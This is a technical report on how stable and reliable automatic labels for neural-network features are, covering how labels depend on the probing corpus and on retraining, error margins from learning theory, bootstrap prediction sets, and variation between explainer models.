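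The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that learns a direction in the network's activations for each concept. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although most of them did well at separating images with the concept from images without it. The low similarity means that a concept's direction depends on the images used to find it. It doesn't mean that either direction is wrong, because several nearly unrelated directions can separate the same images when there are hundreds of dimensions.

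Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing collection that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense for finding out what the network learned, but many developers don't publish their training data, and the network may later receive inputs that differ from that data.

### "Law" or "contracts"?

Keyness analysis explicitly depends on a corpus, because it identifies keywords by comparison with a reference corpus. Suppose a feature fires on the wording of contracts. The table gives invented frequencies per 10,000 tokens for five words, and their log ratios against two reference corpora.

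| Word | Firing tokens | Web text | Court opinions | Log ratio against web text | Log ratio against opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pursuant | 32 | 0.25 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| jurisdiction | 16 | 0.25 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| agreement | 64 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| warranty | 32 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| supplier | 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |

When the feature's firing tokens are compared with web text, "pursuant" and "jurisdiction" rank highest, and an explainer would probably label the feature "law". Those words are unremarkable in court opinions, so comparing the same tokens with that corpus puts "warranty" and "supplier" at the top, which suggests the label "contracts".

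A label that fits a feature in one corpus may not fit it in another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 web passages concern the law, and a feature fires only on the 80 that contain contract terms. The label "law" then predicts the feature's firing with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8. In 10,000 passages from court opinions, all of which concern the law, the feature fires only on the 300 that quote a contract, so the precision of "law" falls to 0.03. The label "contracts" has a precision and recall of 1 in both corpora.

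A typical test on web text would rarely distinguish the two labels. Only 20 of the 9,920 passages on which the feature does not fire concern the law, so a sample of ten random inactive passages has a 2% chance of including one. Court opinions contain many legal passages on which the feature does not fire.

### The same features on four text corpora

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested how much the probing corpus matters for SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers labelled and scored the same features separately on four corpora: the Pile (also the SAEs' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and GitHub code.

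Average scores barely changed between corpora. On Pythia, the average detection score (AUC) stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four. Individual features' scores were much less stable. The researchers measured this stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if each feature's score is the same on every corpus, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor.

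| Score | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are also the ones that express the labelled concept.

A low correlation between the Pile and GitHub code could just mean that some features are specific to code. According to the paper, this can't explain poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The ten highest-scoring features on the Pile and the ten highest-scoring on C4 overlapped slightly less than chance would predict, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. About 190 features fired in all four corpora, so two random sets of ten would share about half a feature on average, and the difference between one shared feature and none is mostly luck.

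Much of the instability probably has nothing to do with the corpus. When the researchers kept the Pile and only drew new examples from it, the correlation for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, no higher overall than when they changed the corpus. Each corpus also contained only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, which left many features with fewer than ten activating examples.

The study is clearer about scores than about labels. A feature's labels stayed similar in wording across conditions, according to two automatic measures, even when the scores changed a lot. But such measures can also give high values to descriptions of different things, so to interpret this result we would need to know how similar the labels of unrelated features are. The corpus also affected which features could be labelled, because a feature must fire to get a label. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258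 fired at least once on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

### Carrying a label to new text

A more direct test is to write a label using one corpus and apply it to another. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did this for medical search. They trained an SAE on representations of whole texts from CURE, a collection of medical questions and passages, and used the same collection to label its features. They then tested these labels, unchanged, on five other medical collections.

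Each feature had three kinds of description: a list of words with high TF-IDF scores, a label written by a language model, and some of the raw excerpts the model had used to write the label. A judge used each description to estimate how likely the feature was to fire on each of up to three texts where it fired strongly and three where it was inactive. The table shows the average correlation between these estimates and the truth.

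| Collection | TF-IDF words | Written label | Raw excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.308 |
| MIRIAD | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.216 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.183 |
| Medical Sciences | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| NFCorpus | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.190 |
| Biology | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.142 |

The written labels kept between half and three-quarters of their predictive power. The word lists did almost as well everywhere, so the language model's more general wording gave little advantage on new text.

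Similarity of genre was a poor predictor of how well labels would transfer. CURE and NFCorpus both draw on biomedical literature, while the Bioinformatics and Medical Sciences collections combine internet forum questions with web pages and Wikipedia articles. Yet the labels did worse on NFCorpus than on Bioinformatics or Medical Sciences.

The drop may occur because the labels fit the new texts less well or because the new texts are harder to judge, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Suppose a label from CURE scores 0.29 on another collection. If a label written from that collection also scored 0.29 there, the CURE label would fit the new texts as well as the new one. If the new label scored 0.44, the CURE label would be too specific to its source.

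One of the paper's examples may be a label that depends on the corpus. A feature labelled "pandemic impact" fires on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, and on a relevant passage about kidney stones. The feature may respond to the effects of illness in general, and may have been given this label because so much recent medical literature is about the pandemic.

Labels can also depend on language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.64 for labels of multilingual features. It attributes the low recall to explainers seeing only the strongest activations, which often came from one or a few languages, so the labels missed weaker activations in others. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) tested features instead of labels. Its classifiers,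 which used SAE features to recognise toxic text in five languages, did moderately worse when trained on English than when trained on the language they were tested on. The best features for recognising toxicity in English are therefore not necessarily the best for Russian.

### Retraining the autoencoder

The experiments so far kept the features fixed. If someone trains a new SAE, an existing label is useful only if the new SAE has a matching feature.

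Many SAE features don't reappear when an SAE is retrained, even on identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared under different starting weights. SAEs that encourage sparsity with a penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up activations, not a definitive list of the features a model uses.

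The missing features may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features had little effect. A label that disappears with retraining is therefore more likely to describe a minor feature.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, and matched the features one to one. For each feature, they found the best counterpart twice, once from the encoder's weights and once from the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both searches chose the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. These are the results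 for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE design | Training tokens | Both searches agree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (sparsity penalty) | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU (sparsity penalty) | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

With much less data, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features match.

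Labels can differ even where both searches agree. One feature of a 5-million-token SAE had a label about medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the reference SAE had one about mathematical expressions and code. Their directions were moderately similar (0.4 to 0.6). Another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, had almost identical labels about comparative adjectives. These two pairs and a third with very low similarity were hand-picked, so they don't establish how often labels change.

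It is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the data. Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens might also share only a minority of features. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, which is hard to reconcile with their fixed batch size. If the SAEs trained on less data also had fewer updates, some of their features may not have been fully trained.

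Label scores also depend on which activations the SAE is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation furthest from those already chosen. This method favours unusual activations, and on Gemma the ones it selected were 19–29% larger on average. SAEs trained on its selections had better label scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstructed the model's ordinary activations less well. A higher average label score can therefore come from training an SAE on less typical activations.

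Changing the data completely alters feature directions more than changing the random seed does. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) trained separate SAEs on images and text, then compared features that tended to fire together. The average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) was 0.17 between two SAEs for the same kind of data and 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE. Even when both features in a pair were among the most stable 5%, the distance was about 0.27. The same label might fit both features, since they fire on related inputs, but a monitor or an intervention that uses the text feature's direction could work badly on images.

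### Mixing corpora and comparing them

One remedy is to use a more varied probing corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and checked that the strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. A pattern that holds in both legal documents and chat logs is less likely to be a peculiarity of either. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text, because all its top examples might then come from a single dataset.

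Stratified sampling prevents this by taking a set number of examples from each source. In the contract example, an explainer would see firing and non-firing passages from both web pages and court opinions, which would support the label "contracts" over "law". However, equal quotas distort base rates, so the analyst has to reweight the results before calculating precision. A stratified corpus also covers only the sources someone thought to include.

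Another remedy is to label the feature separately on each corpus and then test every label on every corpus. This supplies the comparison missing from the medical study, and it distinguishes several situations that a single average would hide:

- If a label does as well on a new corpus as a label written there, it has survived the change.
- If each label works only on its own corpus, the feature may respond to several things, or to something broader that neither label describes.
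- If the feature hardly ever fires on one corpus, that corpus can't confirm or refute the label, except by showing whether the labelled concept occurs there without activating the feature.

Agreement between corpora is more informative when the corpora differ more, since two collections of web text, for example, may share the same bias. Scores also vary widely between draws from a single corpus, so an analyst should repeat the draws within each corpus before attributing a disagreement to the change of corpus.

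A new corpus usually differs from the old one in subject, style and vocabulary at once. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) avoids this by testing labels on the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings. A feature that stops firing when only the script changes probably responds to written form, even if its label describes a meaning. The design can't test whether a label holds for new subjects, because the content stays the same.

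### Reading labels from the weights

It is also possible to leave the probing corpus out altogether. A model's own weights show which tokens push a feature's activation up, and which next tokens the feature makes more likely. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two scores for every token t in the model's vocabulary:

input score = e · E(t)  and  output score = d · U(t).

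Here e is the feature's column of encoder weights and d is its decoder direction, which the researchers normalise first. E(t) is the token's embedding, and U(t) is the vector of weights the model uses to calculate the probability that t comes next. Each dot product is large when its two vectors point in similar directions.

The highest-scoring tokens can serve as a label. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, they include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest". For another, they include "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, a range that an English probing corpus would not show.

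Most features have no such clear list. Liu and Deng required that a feature's top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and that its scores be concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met all three conditions. That share depends on the thresholds, which they set so that half of the features in one layer passed each condition. If the conditions were independent, an eighth of that layer's features would pass all three, whatever the features were like.

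Liu and Deng's checks support the classification. A language model that judged whether the tokens formed a coherent group agreed closely with the classification (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In 88–100% of pairs, switching off a feature that met the conditions changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that did not. The researchers acknowledge that this confirms what a feature does to the output but not what activates it.

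The usefulness of each score also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers had a coherent list of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. Input tokens showed the opposite pattern. Token lists leave out context, so they can't separate two senses of the same word. This method needs no probing corpus, but the SAE's weights were learned from a training corpus.

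*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) avoids that dependence by working with the model's own neurons. Its method, ROTATE, rotates a neuron's weights to a nearby direction that strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. It then hides those tokens and repeats the search, so a neuron with several meanings yields several directions, called channels. The researchers report that different random starting points lead to the same channels.

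Each test of a channel's description used 40 texts that matched it and 40 that did not, all written by a language model. The description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others, at the 0.05 level. Across four layers of two models, 46–71% of ROTATE's descriptions passed, compared with 33–49% of descriptions based on SAE features. The random baseline passed 17–25% of the time, well above the 5% one might expect by chance. Texts about any particular topic probably differ from neutral texts in ways that affect many neurons, so passing this test is only modest evidence that a description is specific.

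ROTATE finds its channels without any text, but the language model that described them received each channel's top 50 tokens and its strongest examples from 2 million tokens of the Pile. A description that relied on those examples could change with the corpus, like any other label. Using only the top tokens would prevent this, but the language model would then have to infer the context in which the neuron fires without examples.

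## How certain is the label chosen for one feature?

Even if the probing corpus contains the right kind of input, it is only a sample, and another sample might have put a different label first. To study this uncertainty, Yan and colleagues derive a limit on how far a label's score in the sample can be from its true score, and they resample the data to see how often a different label comes first.

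### Labelling as learning in reverse

In automatic labelling, a program searches for the human concept that best reproduces a feature of an existing network, much as supervised learning searches for a network that reproduces labels supplied by people. Both choose the candidate that scores best on a finite sample, so a label can fit the probing corpus better than it fits other inputs, just as a network can do better on its training data than on new data. Yan and colleagues therefore borrow their method from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies this problem.

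Take accuracy as the score, and suppose someone has chosen a single label in advance. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that its accuracy on n independent inputs differs from its true accuracy by r or more. That probability is at most 2e^(−2nr²). To cover a whole candidate set C with a total error probability of δ, each candidate gets an allowance of δ/|C|, as in the Bonferroni correction. Solving for r gives

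r = √[ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's sample score is then within r of its true score. This includes the chosen candidate, even though the program used the data to choose it.

With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the margin r is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. It would be 0.014 for one label chosen in advance and 0.026 for 20,000 candidates. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

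The same margin limits how much worse the chosen label can be than the best one. If the chosen label has a sample accuracy of 0.900, its true accuracy is at least 0.877. The label with the highest true accuracy scored at most 0.900 in the sample, or it would have been chosen, so its true accuracy is at most 0.923. The chosen label's true accuracy is therefore within 0.046, or 2r, of the best.

The theorem requires a finite candidate set, so it can cover labels written by a language model if their length is limited. Counting every sequence of up to ten words from a 20,000-word vocabulary gives about 10⁴³ possible labels. With 10,000 inputs, the margin for all of them together is about 0.07, which is still usable. This calculation, which is not in the paper, applies only to the score of a written label. It doesn't show that the label is close to the best one, because the language model doesn't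 compare all the labels it could have written.

### Margins for other scores

Yan and colleagues give similar margins for four other scores, replacing n in the formula with a smaller number each time. They call precision what this report calls recall, and vice versa, so the table translates their terms. The example has 10,000 inputs, of which 500 activate the feature, ten contain the concept and nine do both. AUROC, also abbreviated AUC, is here the probability that a random input with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random input without it.

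| Score | What replaces n | Value in the example | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All inputs | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Recall (their "precision") | Inputs on which the feature fires | 500 | 0.10 |
| IoU | Inputs on which the feature fires or the concept is present | 501 | 0.10 |
| Precision (their "recall") | Inputs that contain the concept | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the concept's frequency | 10 | 0.73 |

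A margin of 0.73 is useless for a score that runs from 0 to 1. *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, gives the AUROC formula. AUROC compares every input that contains the concept with every input that doesn't, so when only ten inputs contain it, replacing one of those ten can change the score by up to 0.1. Replacing one input changes accuracy by at most 0.0001. Guaranteeing a given margin for AUROC takes a sample 1/[ρ(1 − ρ)] times as large as for accuracy, where ρ is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept. The sample must be four times as large when half the inputs contain the concept and about 1,000 times as large when one in 1,000 does.

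Accuracy's small margin helps little with rare concepts. If a feature fires on one input in 1,000, an unrelated label that is just as rare scores only about 0.002 below the correct one. Reducing 2r to 0.002 would take about 5.3 million inputs.

The theorem also uses one margin for all candidates, but the margins for precision, IoU and AUROC differ from concept to concept. When they differ, the gap between the chosen label and the best one is at most the sum of their two margins. A rare candidate can also be chosen by chance, as "Ormskirk" was in the ranking by mutual information.

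All these margins are worst cases, and real errors are often smaller. When Yan and colleagues tested output neurons of an image classifier on real images, the error in AUROC fell unusually fast as the sample grew. They suggest this happened because such neurons separate their classes so well.

### Two simulations

Yan and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data in which they knew the true scores. In the first simulation, a feature fired on 5% of inputs. They drew 1,000 datasets of each size and recorded the error that only 5% of the datasets exceeded. One concept was also present in 5% of inputs, and the feature fired on 60% of its occurrences. For this concept, accuracy converged to its true value fastest, followed by AUROC, then by IoU, precision and recall at similar rates.

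The other concept was present in 0.1% of inputs, as in the table above, and the feature fired on 90% of the inputs that contained it. Accuracy was again fastest. AUROC and precision now did much worse than IoU and recall, as the formulas predict. Yan and colleagues conclude that analysts can reduce the error for rare concepts by switching to another score.

That advice needs a qualification because the recall of the rare concept is only 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, the typical 95% error in recall would be about 0.012, which is small in absolute terms but about two-thirds of the true value. The corresponding error in precision would be about 0.19, or about a fifth of the true value of 0.9. The absolute error in recall becomes small with relatively few inputs partly because recall is close to zero.

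The second simulation included the search for a label. Each run generated 1,000 concepts, with frequencies between 0.01% and 10% and random amounts of overlap with the feature. The program chose the concept with the best sample score, and the researchers measured how far its true score fell below the best true score among the 1,000 concepts. For every score, this shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs.

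### Letting resamples vote

A margin on the score doesn't show which other labels were close to winning. For this, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate new samples when only one is available. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works as follows:

1. Draw inputs at random from the probing corpus until the new dataset is as large as the original. Each draw is from the full corpus, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
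2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the winning label.
3. Repeat this K times and count each label's wins as votes.
4. Add labels to the prediction set, starting with the one that has the most votes, until together they have at least t votes.

Suppose 100 resamples of a feature that fires on contracts give these invented counts:

| Label | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
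| contracts | 61 | 61 |
| law | 22 | 83 |
| insurance | 9 | 92 |
| leases | 5 | 97 |
| courts | 3 | 100 |

With a threshold of 95, the prediction set contains the first four labels. The 61 votes for "contracts" show how often the method would choose that label if the data varied as the resamples do, not how likely the label is to be correct.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 100 resamples and a threshold of 95. *Network Dissection* gave steadier and more concrete labels than *CLIP-Dissect*, which produced words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that *Network Dissection* benefits from using the location of each concept within an image. They also compared the two methods on two other image networks. In the next table, the top share is the average percentage of resamples in which a feature received its most frequent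 label, and the set size is the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of resamples.

| Network | *Network Dissection*: top share | Set size | *CLIP-Dissect*: top share | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 | 53.7% | 5.6 |

*Network Dissection* is more stable on the first two networks but much less stable on ConvNeXt, so its advantage on ResNet-50 doesn't hold for every network. Even on ResNet-50, about one resample in five produces a label other than the most frequent one, and a catalogue that prints only the top label doesn't show this.

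The procedure can add little running time because the network has to process each input only once. For *CLIP-Dissect* with 1,198 candidate concepts, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time, but with 20,000 candidates, the resampling took longer than computing the activations.

### Does the prediction set contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the prediction set's coverage, the probability that it contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least a fixed gap, Δ. If every sample score is within Δ/2 of its true value, the right label wins. The probability p that a single run fails is therefore at most the δ for which r equals Δ/2. For accuracy with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates, this gives

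p = 2,000 e^(−5,000Δ²).

The value of p is less than 1% for a lead of 0.05 but 67% for a lead of 0.04. For leads below about 0.039, the formula gives a value above 1, so there is no guarantee. Lists of candidates often contain near-synonyms, such as "contracts" and "agreements", whose true scores may differ by much less than that.

The next step is to count votes. If the labels in the set have at least t of the K votes, any label outside it has at most K − t. With a threshold of 95 out of 100, the set can miss the right label only if at least 95 runs chose something else. If the runs are independent, the coverage is therefore at least the probability of 94 or fewer failures:

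Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to t − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K.

The paper's main text and appendix give different formulas, and neither matches the corrected one. Both stop the sum at K − k(S) − 1, where k(S) is the number of votes for labels in the set, and the appendix also swaps p and 1 − p. For the vote count above, with a p of 0.05, the lower bound on coverage is 0.12 with the main text's formula, practically zero with the appendix's, and practically 1 with the corrected sum. The main text's bound also falls as the set gains votes, reaching zero for a set with all 100, although adding labels to a set can't make it less likely to contain the right one. The error comes from a step in the proof that adds up the probabilities of getting few successful runs instead of those of getting many.

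The corrected guarantee looks too good. Its proof assumes that the runs are independent, but bootstrap resamples all come from one dataset and share its chance patterns. Suppose a single run finds the right label only 10% of the time. In runs on 100 fresh datasets, that label would have a 94% chance of getting at least six votes, enough to put it in the set. But if "law" leads "contracts" by a wide margin in the original sample through bad luck, it will also lead in nearly every resample. If all the resamples agree, 100 runs provide no more information than one, and the coverage is 10%.

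The votes can be misleading when two labels tie. If two labels are equally good and far better than the rest, each would win on about half of fresh datasets. But with 100 resamples of a single dataset, all splits of the votes between them are about equally likely. One or the other would get at least 75 votes about half the time. About 12% of the time, one would get at least 95 votes, which would leave the other out of the prediction set.

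Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a ranking correctly in large samples only when the candidates are clearly separated. When candidates are nearly tied, it understates the uncertainty. Drawing resamples smaller than the original dataset helps because the extra noise makes small accidental leads matter less, but it also makes real leads harder to detect. When Hall and Miller ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, using resamples about a third of the original size made the intervals for the schools' ranks 58% longer on average.

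The assumption of a fixed gap rules out ties. But if the right label leads by 0.05 in the example above, a single run on the original data finds it with over 99% probability, so a prediction set is hardly needed. Prediction sets are most useful when several labels are close, but the theorem helps least in that case.

### A set that allows for ties

Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, construct a set without assuming a gap. Their method tests each candidate against its strongest rival and uses separate data to choose the rival and to make the comparison. For labels, it would work like this:

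1. Split the inputs into two halves.
2. For each candidate, use one half to find the rival with the fewest errors.
3. On the other half, test whether the rival makes significantly fewer errors than the candidate.
4. Keep the candidate in the set unless it loses this test.

In an invented example, each half has 1,000 independent inputs and "contracts" is the strongest rival of both "law" and "agreements". On the second half, "law" makes 0.02 more errors per input than "contracts", with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference is 2.1 standard errors, above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64, so "law" drops out. "Agreements" makes 0.004 more errors per input than "contracts", with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the difference is 0.6 standard errors and "agreements" stays.

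The test needs no correction for the number of candidates, because the set misses the best label only if that label's own test wrongly excludes it. The guarantee holds even when candidates are tied or strongly correlated, but it is exact only in the limit of large samples. Each half of the data is used for only one of the two steps. Because the test compares averages, it suits accuracy better than IoU or F1, which are ratios.

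"Coverage" can mean several things when labels tie for best. Kim and Ramdas's main method includes each of the best labels with a probability of at least 95%. Including all of them at once with that probability is a stricter requirement, and including at least one is a looser one. A user who needs only one good description could accept the looser guarantee, but someone checking whether "deception" is among the best labels needs at least Kim and Ramdas's guarantee.

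### Resampling whole documents

The analysis so far assumes that the inputs are independent. This is reasonable for many image collections, but excerpts from the same document tend to resemble one another. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole documents and keep all the excerpts from each.

Suppose a label leads only because of 30 excerpts from one novel. If the program resamples excerpts, the chance that all 30 are missing from a resample is about one in ten trillion, so the label will keep most of its support. If it resamples documents, the novel is missing from about 37% of resamples, and the label loses its lead in every one of those.

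The margins also change if an analyst treats the average accuracy within each document as one observation. On their project page, Yan and colleagues add the condition that the score must lie between 0 and 1, and this average meets it. If 10,000 excerpts come from 500 equally long documents, the margin for 1,000 candidates is then 0.10 instead of 0.023. This is cautious because it ignores any precision gained from having 20 excerpts per document.

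The effect of clustering varies between datasets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for related questions made the standard errors of language-model test scores up to three times as large. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models on research ideas. Resampling whole groups of related items widened its confidence intervals by only 11–27%, and the most common ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

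Interpretability researchers have begun to resample in this way. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), which compares SAEs for models of heart recordings, resamples patients and keeps all of each patient's records. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples clusters where possible. For one set of its results, the researchers hadn't kept the 670 individual judgments, so they calculated the interval as if they had 52 observations, one for each prompt.

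Another option, the hierarchical bootstrap, draws documents at random and then excerpts at random within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more conservative, because it also accounts for chance in which texts the researcher got from each source. It could suit a labelling program that reads only a few excerpts from each long document.

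### Stable labels can be wrong

Resampling can reveal only the errors that vary from one resample to another. In the hospital example, where a neuron that responds to markings on X-rays is labeled "lung opacity", the wrong label could win in every resample. This could also happen if the correct concept is missing from the candidate set, because the best remaining label may lead by a wide margin. A bad score can also produce perfect agreement. If a program ranked labels by recall alone, the label "text" would never lose to a more specific label, because it applies to every excerpt that makes the feature fire.

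Biologists have faced this problem with evolutionary trees. They resample genetic data, build a tree from each resample and report the share of trees that contain a given branch (*A machine-learning-based alternative to phylogenetic bootstrap*). Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, warn that this share can be very high for incorrect branches when researchers join hundreds or thousands of genome segments into one dataset. Different segments can support different trees, and the standard bootstrap ignores these differences. Pooling several sources into one probing corpus could hide disagreements between them in the same way.

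An unstable label can still be correct. If the votes split evenly between similar words such as "bus" and "coach", either may be a good description, and the instability matters little in practice. A split between unrelated words such as "bus" and "tent" would be more worrying.

Formal guarantees of stability have the same limitation. *Certified Circuits* studies circuits, the groups of network components that carry out a task, and keeps only components whose role is stable across random subsets of the data. This guarantees that the selected circuit stays the same if someone edits a limited number of examples. A similar guarantee for labels would protect against a few odd documents or images, but not against the hospital's markings, which appear on all of its X-rays.

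## How should the uncertainty of a machine-written label be reported?

A language model that writes labels may describe the same excerpts differently each time, whereas a program that picks labels from a fixed list will usually pick the same one given the same data and settings. The model's label also depends on the prompt and on which excerpts it sees, and the judge that scores the label makes errors too. Bootstrapping the corpus does not measure the variation in labels or the judge's errors unless the analyst also reruns the model and checks the judge.

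### Running the explainer again

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test in which the right answer was known. The researchers trained a model to follow a decision tree that used a car's fuel economy, interior and horsepower. They then asked an interpretability agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments, to find the rule. In five runs, the agent never recovered the whole tree, and it reported a differently structured rule almost every time. The rules' accuracy on new data ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. To limit the effect of outliers, the researchers drop the best and worst of five runs and average the other three. This average summarises the agent's typical performance, but someone who runs it only once needs to know the full range.

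Ordinary labelling pipelines also vary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how scores change between corpora. It also had two language models label the same features, and reworded each label three times without changing its meaning. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every feature keeps the same score.

| Score | New explainer, Pythia | New explainer, Apertus | New wording, Pythia | New wording, Apertus |
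|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Detection scores are fairly stable when the explainer changes, but much less stable when new excerpts are drawn. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even when only the label's wording changes. This may be partly because the average fuzzing score was about 0.55, close to guessing, so there were few real differences between features to detect. The rewording results may slightly overstate reliability, because the same model reworded and judged the labels.

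A label's score can change even when the label doesn't. For one Pythia feature, five draws of excerpts produced almost identical labels, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The average simulation score for about 240 features also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. Chance differences between individual features would move this average by only about 0.02, so something that affected all the features must have changed between draws. The paper suggests that the texts used for scoring caused the shift, since the labels barely changed.

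Labels vary between explainers partly because some explainers are better than others. *FADE* (2025) found that stronger explainers wrote better labels, and that labels improved when the explainer was given more examples. A report should therefore name the explainer and its version. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral each wrote labels and judged the other's, which prevents either model from favouring its own. But if Qwen's labels score higher, the reason may be that Qwen writes better labels or that Mistral is a more capable judge. Having each model judge both sets of labels would help to separate these explanations.

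### Comparing labels in different words

Suppose an explainer labels one feature ten times, using new excerpts each time. It produces "contract wording" four times, "the language of contracts" twice, "terms of a legal agreement" once, "legal language" twice and "warranties" once. Two randomly chosen runs have identically worded labels only 18% of the time, which exaggerates the disagreement because the first three labels mean much the same thing.

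One solution is to group labels by meaning. Two labels belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a person or language model can judge. "Contract wording" implies "legal language", but not the other way round, so they belong in different groups. The ten runs then fall into groups of seven, two and one, and two runs picked at random agree 49% of the time. The analyst can count each run as a vote for its group and build a prediction set from the votes.

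Automatic similarity measures are quicker but harder to interpret. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the average similarity of two labels for the same Pythia feature was 0.94 for rewordings, 0.89 for different draws and 0.85 for different explainers. The figure for rewordings is roughly the highest similarity to expect. To choose a threshold for "same meaning", the analyst also needs the typical similarity of labels for unrelated features, which may be high too.

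The other solution is to compare the inputs each label applies to. A judge applies both labels to the same texts, and the analyst calculates the IoU, also called the Jaccard index, of the two sets. Suppose that, among 10,000 passages, "contract wording" applies to 300, "terms of a legal agreement" applies to 320 and both apply to 280. Their IoU is 280/340, or 0.82. If "legal language" applies to 1,000 passages, including all 300 about contracts, its IoU with "contract wording" is only 0.30. These two labels still agree on 93% of all passages, but simple agreement, like accuracy, is misleading for rare concepts.

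Judge errors lower the IoU. Suppose a judge detects 90% of the 300 contract passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If its errors were independent between runs, applying the same label twice would give an IoU of only about 0.21. Real errors probably recur on the same passages, so the actual IoU would be higher. Judging one label twice shows how high the IoU can be in practice.

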